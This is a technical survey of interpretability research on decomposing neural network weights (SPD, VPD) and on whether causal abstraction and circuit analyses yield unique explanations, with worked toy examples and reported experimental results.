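Each subcomponent reads one direction $v_c$ from its input and writes one direction $u_c$. Storing these two vectors takes far less memory than storing a full component, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Subcomponents that work together can later be grouped into full components.

SPD defines the *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ of a subcomponent as the extent to which it can't be removed on input $x$ without changing the output. Measuring this directly would take too many runs, so a small neural network for each subcomponent learns to predict it from $v_c\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation that the matrix receives. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number

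$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1-g_c(x))\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1},$$

and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays in full, one with importance 0 can take any strength, and one with importance 0.95 loses at most 5%. The *stochastic reconstruction loss* is the difference between the outputs of this randomly altered network and the original. The other main losses are the squared error on the weights and a penalty $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$, which pushes importances towards zero. A version of the reconstruction loss that alters one layer at a time reduces noise.

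Requiring that any combination of unimportant subcomponents can be removed is stricter than requiring that they can all be removed at once, and it deals with one form of phantom structure. In the network with two identical units, the inflated outgoing weights are 101 and −100. Suppose we split them into a weight of 1 and a weight of 100 from the first unit, and a weight of −100 from the second. Removing the 100 and the −100 together leaves the output at $u$, but removing only one gives $-99u$ or $101u$, so both count as important and the decomposition needs three subcomponents. If we merge the pair into the single subcomponent $100\cdot(1,-1)$, it contributes nothing on any input, and the decomposition needs only one. The losses are therefore lower when the strong excitation and inhibition form one unused subcomponent.

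On the toy models of superposition, the vectors SPD found had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the correct ones and were 0.99 to 1.01 times as long. Shrinkage disappeared because SPD penalizes importances rather than the size of the weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix into the network with five features. SPD split this network into five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, while APD failed on the same network. Methods that learn sparse features can keep dividing such a linear map into more specialized pieces as the dictionary grows, a problem called *feature splitting*.

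The two methods disagreed about the network that computes 100 functions with 50 units. Both split the hidden layer's input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function. APD also split the output matrix into roughly 100 pieces, but SPD split it into 50 that were active together for every function and so behaved like a single component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD is right and APD went wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. They hadn't been sure of the correct answer beforehand, so this test is weaker evidence than the others about whether SPD recovers known mechanisms.

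### From random to adversarial removal

Random removal can miss errors that cancel on average. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unimportant each push an output by 1, half of them up and half down. Multiplying each push by a random number between 0 and 1 typically gives a total effect of about 3, but removing only the downward pushes gives 50.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore choose some of the strengths to do as much damage as possible. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), uses gradient ascent to search the permitted strengths for those that change the predictions most, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. Its full loss is

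$$\mathcal L = \beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3\sum_{c,t} g_{c,t}^{\,p} + \beta_4\sum_{c,t} g_{c,t}^{\,p}\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{t'} g_{c,t'}^{\,p}\Big) + \beta_5\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens in a batch, and averaging factors are left out.

The fourth term penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens. Two mechanisms that never work on the same text can add up to a matrix of rank one, and SPD's loss doesn't favor separating them. The term is about 9,970 if the combined subcomponent is fully important on 1,000 tokens, but about 8,970 if two subcomponents cover 500 tokens each. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed subcomponents that did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along $v_c$ and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

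The last term involves $\Delta$, the difference between the original matrices and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD treats $\Delta$ as an extra piece, so the pieces add up exactly to the original weights. VPD also gives $\Delta$ zero importance on every input, so the output must not depend on it.

Adversarial removal also guards against decompositions that only memorize. For every training input, one could invent a weight vector that gives the right output on that input, treat it as important only there, and put the rest of the weights in a component that is never important. This decomposition would reconstruct the training outputs perfectly using one component per input, but it would not show how the network works. It fails when the components for other inputs are switched back on. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that if a decomposition passes this test, researchers can also combine explanations,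 so a set of components that explains one input and a set that explains another should together work for both.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Before VPD, researchers had used parameter decomposition to find induction heads in a small transformer trained on a toy task, and applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, none of the SPD work had tested whether the decompositions hold when their pieces are removed adversarially. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on English text and code, and used VPD to decompose its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were ever noticeably important. On average, each token needed 205 of these, about 2%.

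| Weights in use | Loss (nats per token) | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

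The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. A rise of only 0.23 nats gives the model the same loss it had after 12% of its training. Removing the unimportant subcomponents entirely raises the loss more than removing random amounts of them, so together they still carry some of what the model learned.

Adversarial removal does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320.

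Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by using each to replace all four MLP layers. VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active pieces or parameters. This measure favors VPD, because VPD is trained to match the model's predictions, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's output. When the training goals were matched, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it was less prone to overfitting its goal.

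The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, as long as importances below 0.1 were ignored. The test was whether a language model could pick out the one passage that didn't activate a given subcomponent or feature. As the number of available subcomponents grew eightfold, the number that VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use rose roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This supports the claim that VPD avoids feature splitting.

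### Attention that no single head performs

VPD divides a layer's query, key, value and output matrices without regard to heads, so a subcomponent can span several. If $u^h$ is the part of a write direction that belongs to head $h$, the head's attention score between tokens $m$ and $n$ becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_{Q,c}\cdot x_m)\;\big[(u^h_{Q,c})^\top R_{m-n}\,u^h_{K,c'}\big]\;(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_n).$$

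The number in square brackets measures how strongly the pair interacts at distance $m-n$, where $R_{m-n}$ is the rotation from the model's position encoding. The remaining query–key freedom doesn't change this number, so it doesn't depend on a head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

One head in the model's second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. This attention comes from a query subcomponent that is important on 96.7% of tokens and a key subcomponent that is important on 99.8%. The pair interacts strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query subcomponents had almost no such effect. The same query subcomponent also combines with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and newlines to direct attention to earlier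 boundaries in the text, at short range in some heads and long range in others.

A more selective query subcomponent responds strongly to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "exists", but is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here". It interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to "it" and another that responds mostly to "there". Together, the three detect phrases like "it is" and "there are", mainly in one head and less so in another. The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

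### Why small subnetworks may mislead

To trace a prediction through all the layers, Bushnaq and colleagues draw *attribution graphs*, whose nodes are subcomponents at particular tokens. If $a_c$ is the activation of subcomponent $c$, an edge from $c'$ to $c$ has the strength

$$\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{\!*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'},$$

where the star means that the derivative ignores effects that pass through other subcomponents. They then search for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves a single prediction.

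In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A search without an adversary found just six subcomponents that, on their own, give it a probability of 0.895. Four carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. But when an adversary could restore any part of the remaining subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

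A search that included an adversary kept 150 subcomponents. Adversarial removal still lowered the probability to 0.443, so even this graph is incomplete. The six subcomponents can produce the right word, but they don't show how the model suppresses the alternatives. The prince version of the prompt gave similar results, with 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess graph.

Bracket matching gave the same contrast. For `< u , v >`, a search without an adversary found 14 subcomponents that predict the closing bracket, and a search with one kept 158. Removing the larger graph's second-layer attention output subcomponents left the probability of the closing bracket near 1 when all the subcomponents outside the graph were off, but reduced it to 0.021 under the adversary. Removing the same subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.015, so the non-adversarial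 test had missed a part of the model that the prediction depends on.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that much of the research on subnetworks probably has this problem, because it tests each subnetwork only with everything else switched off or fixed at a standard value. The nonsense circuits that Drori found in sparse models are further evidence of this. But the argument rests on a few prompts in one small model, and an adversarial test can also be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which the adversary exploits random interference from circuits that the model isn't using, and they don't know how robust a good explanation needs to be. The adversarial results show that a small subnetwork isn't a complete account of a prediction, but its pathways may still play a part in it.

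### Editing one subcomponent

A subcomponent's write direction can be changed without altering the inputs it responds to. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in `:)`, and replaced its write direction with one that strongly favours the token "o". The edited model then completes emoticons as surprised faces.

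Bushnaq and colleagues compared this manual edit with LoRA fine-tuning that aimed for the same change while keeping other predictions fixed. LoRA updates trained on 947 examples were more precise than the manual edit. Updates trained on 10 examples caused less disturbance in the surrounding text but more in the rest of the dataset. The researchers say they picked a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents, so this was a favourable case.

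### What a change of coordinates does

None of these experiments shows whether the decomposition depends on the parametrization. Take a layer with activations $h$, incoming weights $W$ and outgoing weights $A$, and suppose that a symmetry changes these to $Rh$, $RW$ and $AR^{-1}$. We can change the subcomponents in the same way:

$$u_cv_c^\top \to (Ru_c)\,v_c^\top \;\text{ in } W, \qquad u_cv_c^\top \to u_c\,(R^{-\top}v_c)^\top \;\text{ in } A.$$

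For any strengths $m_c$, the altered incoming matrix is then $R$ times its old value, and the altered outgoing matrix is its old value times $R^{-1}$. $R$ and $R^{-1}$ cancel as they do in the original network, so every partly ablated network gives the same outputs as before. The penalties on importance don't change, and neither do the reconstruction losses, whether the strengths are random or adversarial. SPD's importance networks also receive the same inputs, because $(R^{-\top}v_c)\cdot(Rh) = v_c\cdot h$.

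The squared error on the weights does change. If $E$ is the difference between $W$ and the sum of its subcomponents, the error goes from $\lVert E\rVert^2$ to $\lVert RE\rVert^2$, and these are equal for every $E$ only if $R$ is a rotation, a reflection or a reordering. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes errors in the incoming weights count 100 times as much and errors in the outgoing weights a hundredth as much. APD's simplicity loss has the same weakness because it depends on a matrix's singular values, which $R$ can change even though it preserves the rank.

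| Loss | Rotation of the layer | Other invertible change |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in outputs | same | same |
| Penalties on importance | same | same |
| Singular values (APD) | same | can change |
| Squared error on the weights | same | can change |

A decomposition that reproduces the weights exactly has zero error in all coordinates. For SPD, exact decompositions therefore stay equally good when a symmetry is applied to the weights, but the trade-offs between approximate ones can change. VPD reduces the problem by including $\Delta$ in the decomposition, so only the small penalty on the size of $\Delta$ depends on the coordinates. Training could still reach different results, since Adam's steps depend on the axes. VPD's single large importance network also rescales each activation vector to a standard size, and coordinate changes other than rotations affect that scaling.

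This argument covers symmetries, but reparametrizations that preserve a network's outputs only on the training data can fail once subcomponents are removed. For example, two ReLU units that switch on and off together on that data can be merged. Removing part of their incoming weights can make them switch separately, and the merged and unmerged networks then give different outputs.

### Where the unused weights go

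The pieces must add up to the original weights, so some piece must include the weights along a free direction. In VPD, these weights can go into $\Delta$ or into subcomponents that are never important. Because the loss penalizes a large $\Delta$, putting them in never-important subcomponents gives a lower loss.

However, the losses of SPD and VPD don't force the phantom inhibition into a separate subcomponent. The outgoing weights $(101,-100)$ of the inflated network can be split into $(1,0)$, which is important whenever the units are on, and $100\cdot(1,-1)$, which is never important. They can also stay as one subcomponent with the read direction $(101,-100)$. Both versions reproduce the weights and the outputs, and both need one important subcomponent, so all the losses are equal. The phantom inhibition can therefore remain in the entries of a read direction. It doesn't affect the subcomponent's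 activation on the training data, so interpreting a subcomponent by the text that activates it is safer than reading its entries.

APD does break this tie. Its simplicity loss favours the shortest active row with the right output, which is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for both the plain and the inflated network, and the rest can go into a component that is never active. This fits the claim by Braun and colleagues that components ignore directions without activations. SPD dropped the simplicity loss, which fixed the shrinkage but also removed this preference.

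Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) avoid the problem in another way, by working from gradients. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, they compare the network's output on each input with a baseline output and take the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights. They then look for low-rank directions in weight space so that a weighted sum of a few of them reproduces each gradient. In the network with duplicate units, the gradient for the outgoing weights always points along $(1,1)$ because both units have the same activation. The unused direction $(1,-1)$ never appears, and the plain and inflated networks give the same result.

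Gradients depend on the coordinates too. When a unit's incoming weights grow tenfold, their gradient shrinks tenfold, so a squared error on the gradients would give that unit much less influence. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also point out that gradients only approximate the effect of a perturbation, while SPD removes subcomponents and measures the effect.

### Cost, settings and uniqueness

VPD's importance network is a transformer with eight layers and 2,048 dimensions. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Bushnaq and colleagues say that decomposing larger models will require engineering improvements, a better adversary and better importance networks. They also suggest decomposing a model only on the kind of text a researcher cares about.

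SPD no longer needs APD's $k$, but its results still depend on the weight given to the importance penalty. In the network with 100 functions, too small a weight left several subcomponents active for one function, and too large a weight pushed importances below 1 and broke up the component that should have stayed whole. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey consider SPD much less sensitive to this weight than APD is to $k$. They also report that results for networks with several layers varied with the random seed, perhaps because of unlucky starting values.

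Subcomponents aren't always unique. The two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, but also of the rank-one projections onto any other pair of perpendicular directions. Only the sum is meaningful, so subcomponents that are always active together have to be grouped. VPD includes a method for this, but it groups only subcomponents that are important on the same token, so it can miss mechanisms like induction, whose query and key may act on different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune the method carefully and rarely used it, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

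Bushnaq and colleagues use rank and frequency as convenient stand-ins for how complicated a piece of computation is, and say that they have no principled general measure. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but not the function that connects them. The derivatives used to measure this influence can also badly underestimate it when it passes through a saturated attention softmax. So even a correct decomposition doesn't yet give the algorithm that the network runs.

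## Different algorithms that compute the same function

Removing phantom structure should preserve the network's algorithm, but too much invariance removes the algorithm as well. If a description is the same for any two weight settings that compute the same function, it depends only on that function, so a researcher could in principle work it out from inputs and outputs alone. Such a description can't distinguish two networks that reach the same answers by different methods.

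### Adding three numbers

Take a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units, and an output that adds the two hidden values. The *left-first* network computes the hidden pair $(x_1+x_2,\ x_3)$, and the *right-first* network computes $(x_1,\ x_2+x_3)$. Both output $x_1+x_2+x_3$. A family of networks connects them:

$$h(t) = \big(x_1 + (1-t)\,x_2,\;\; t\,x_2 + x_3\big),$$

with the left-first network at $t=0$ and the right-first network at $t=1$. The hidden values add up to the same total for every $t$, so shifting $x_2$ from one unit to the other is a free direction.

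With whitened inputs, the matrix $GM$ that determines the interaction basis is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \text{ (left-first)}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} \text{ (right-first)}.$$

Both have eigenvalues 3 and 0. The feature with eigenvalue 3 is $h_1+h_2 = x_1+x_2+x_3$ in both networks, and the basis drops the other direction because the output doesn't depend on it.

Deleting a single unit would still distinguish the networks, since removing the first hidden unit leaves $x_3$ in the left-first network and $x_2+x_3$ in the right-first one. But the result changes continuously with $t$, and nothing downstream depends on $t$, so it seems reasonable to treat the partial sums as phantom structure. They would matter if a second output depended on the first hidden unit alone. Moving $x_2$ between the hidden units would then change that output, so the direction would no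 longer be free and the interaction basis would keep two features.

### The parity of three bits

The operation $a\oplus b$ gives 1 if exactly one of the bits $a$ and $b$ is 1. The parity of three bits is $x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3$. A left-first network can compute it through the middle values $(x_1\oplus x_2,\ x_3)$ and a right-first network through $(x_1,\ x_2\oplus x_3)$. The last step of both networks computes $h_1+h_2-2h_1h_2$ from the middle values $(h_1, h_2)$. This formula equals $h_1\oplus h_2$ when both values are bits.

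An *interchange intervention* runs a network on a base input but replaces one internal value with the value it has on another input, the donor. Suppose the base is $(0,0,0)$, the donor is $(1,1,0)$, and we replace the first middle value. In the left-first network, the donor's value is $1\oplus1=0$, so the output stays at 0. In the right-first network, it is 1, so the output becomes 1. The intervention therefore distinguishes two networks that agree on all eight inputs.

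The last step uses both middle values, so the two networks differ by more than an arbitrary split of a sum. The step's derivatives are $1-2h_2$ and $1-2h_1$, and averaging their products over the eight inputs makes $M$ the identity matrix, so the interaction basis drops nothing. Its features are the sum and difference of the two middle values, up to scale, and they differ between the networks. On the input $(1,1,0)$, the middle values are $(0,0)$ in the left-first network and $(1,1)$ in the right-first one. Averaging the two middle layers gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and an output of ½, but the correct parity is 0.

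He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a noisy version of the same problem. They construct a recurrent network of four parity units and a feed-forward chain that have the same output probabilities for every input at a particular delay. Input–output tests at that delay cannot distinguish the two networks, however many are run. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four.

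They also trained 30 recurrent networks to track the parity of a sequence of bits, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. In each network, they found the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running parity, meaning that swapping in a donor's values changes the output as it should more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences don't prove that the networks run different algorithms, because splitting one unit into two duplicates, for example, would make the set larger without changing the algorithm.

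### What to ignore and what to keep

A useful description should ignore symmetries such as the order and scale of hidden units, as well as how a network divides up a sum when later steps use only the total. It should keep the intermediate values that later nonlinear steps combine. By this standard, the interaction basis gets both examples right.

Free directions don't mark the boundary reliably, however. Suppose the left-first parity network has spare units with outgoing weights of zero. Their incoming weights can change freely, so they can come to compute parity by the right-first method without affecting the output. The network can then fade out the left-first result and fade in the right-first one:

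$$(1-t)\,(x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3) + t\,(x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3) = x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3.$$

Free directions now connect two different algorithms, and halfway along the path between them the network runs both. The interaction basis changes along this path, which is an advantage here because a description that stayed the same would not show the change in algorithm.

Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a parametrization-invariant representation needs as many parameters as the network's effective parameter count. Full invariance also conflicts with this conjecture, because two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different effective parameter counts.

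*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which small changes to the training settings or starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms for modular addition, called the Clock and the Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel.

### What identical outputs do fix

Identical outputs can determine one layer almost completely. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compare two models whose final hidden states $h(x)$ and $h_*(x)$ have the same dimension $d$. Matrices $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_*$ turn these states into output scores. If the scores agree on every input, then

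$$\Lambda_* h_*(x) = \Lambda h(x).$$

If the hidden states $h(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions and both readout matrices have rank $d$, the scores determine the hidden state, and Lee and Kondor prove that a unique invertible matrix maps $h(x)$ to $h_*(x)$ for every input. If the scores also include biases, the hidden states can differ by a constant shift too, so an invertible affine map relates them. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree, with an error that depends on how well the readout matrices separate the hidden directions.

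The adding networks violate the rank condition because they compute a single output from two hidden units, so their hidden layers can differ by more than a change of basis. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens and far fewer hidden dimensions, so it plausibly satisfies the condition.

If the theorem applies, the final hidden layer contains no information about the algorithm beyond what the outputs already show, except for an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Any further evidence about the algorithm has to come from earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

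### Many explanations for one network

Even with full access to a network, the usual tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute $x_1\oplus x_2$. It was small enough for them to check every subnetwork, and they found 85 that compute the function perfectly on their own. They then counted the ways to read each subnetwork's units as logic gates whose values always match the activations, and found about 536 per subnetwork on average, or about 45,500 in total.

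They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for units that match the algorithms' intermediate variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once lowered these numbers, probably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone had 3,209 valid subnetworks.

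These numbers don't all represent different algorithms, since the same algorithm in different units counts as a separate explanation. Méloux and colleagues also tested each subnetwork with everything else removed, and adversarial removal showed that kind of test to be too lenient in a language model. A stricter test might leave far fewer candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should include reasons for leaving out the parts it excludes.

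*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for the same problem in pretrained language models from three families. For each question, it tests every subset of a group of neurons that a standard analysis would report. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Causal abstraction and the choice of map

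*Causal abstraction* formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A network implements it if the network's activations can be mapped to these variables so that interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Researchers usually measure this with *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

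A trained network rarely stores each variable in its own units. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and swap values in those coordinates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. No group of the network's units represented "this pair matches", but rotating the layer's activations revealed variables that did.

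*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction also still holds after an invertible transformation of the network's activations, because invertible maps can be composed. If any alignment map is allowed, causal abstraction is therefore invariant under a very large set of changes, and the same objection applies to it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that unrestricted maps make the notion empty. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it:

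- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The parity example shows how this can happen. Give the left-first network a third middle unit that stores $x_1$ but feeds into nothing, so the middle values are $p = x_1\oplus x_2$, $q = x_3$ and $r = x_1$. The alignment map

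$$(p,\,q,\,r)\;\to\;(r,\;\; p\oplus q\oplus r,\;\; q)$$

is invertible on bits, and its second coordinate equals $x_2\oplus x_3$. Now replace the first coordinate with a donor's value $x_1'$ and convert back. To keep the second coordinate fixed, the inverse map has to change $p$, and the output becomes $x_1'\oplus x_2\oplus x_3$. This is exactly what the right-first algorithm predicts, although no unit in the network computes $x_2\oplus x_3$. The map did the computation itself. Without the unused copy of $x_1$, no map could do this, because the middle layer wouldn't determine $x_1$.

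Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using the task with two pairs of objects. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units and compared rotations with flexible nonlinear maps. For two plausible algorithms, IIA fell substantially in the third layer with rotations but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. Nonlinear maps also gave an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights. For an algorithm that copies the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggest this was because the nonlinear maps weren't powerful enough.

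They repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name of the person who receives the object. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned it. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) under a flexible map is therefore no evidence that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

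### Limiting the maps

The most direct reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Some features also may not have linear representations.

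Lee and Kondor offer a principled restriction, but only for the last layer and for *probes*, which are simple functions that read a property from activations. They consider finite-dimensional families of probes in which, after any affine change of coordinates, each probe can be replaced by another from the same family that gives the same scores. The only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case.

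*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too, because some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesized variable. In one example, the subject's gender appears to control whether a verb is singular or plural. In tasks where rotations were too restrictive to find meaningful features, more general linear maps also increased the risk of such false pathways.

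### New inputs and simpler descriptions

An explanation can also be tested on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement an algorithm under a contrived map, but argue that this is a good explanation only if it helps predict behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by first judging each pair, the same method should work with arrows.

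This test can't rule out every contrived map. The parity map above works for all eight possible inputs, so there is no unseen input on which it could fail. Simplicity is a better criterion in this case, because the left-first explanation needs no map, while the right-first explanation needs one that computes parities itself.

Researchers have no agreed way to weigh the complexity of a map against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that an earlier debate about how complex probes should be didn't settle the question either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected merely because it uses one more unit than another.

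### Accepting several explanations

Alternatively, a network may have several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use this to compare models without identifying their algorithms. They call two explanations equivalent if the same networks can implement both. To test this, they alter parts of each model that don't matter for the task, which gives many variants with the same explanation. They then check whether a model's hidden states are more similar, by a linear measure, to those of its own variants than to those of the other model.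 If not, the two models probably share an explanation, and their *congruity* score is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva tested their measure of congruity on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of naming the recipient in a sentence, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits. The method requires choosing a level of detail, because without one the notion of equivalence breaks down, as Sun and Toneva show.

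Some claims remain true even if there are many explanations. For example, "at least one pair of attention heads carries the answer" is still true if several pairs do. He et al. developed a procedure that keeps running interventions until there is enough evidence for such a claim at a chosen error rate. It certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

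Having several explanations is a bigger problem when people act on them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis and follows the results to a statement that a company might file with a regulator. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the filing's content could depend on choices the regulator never sees.
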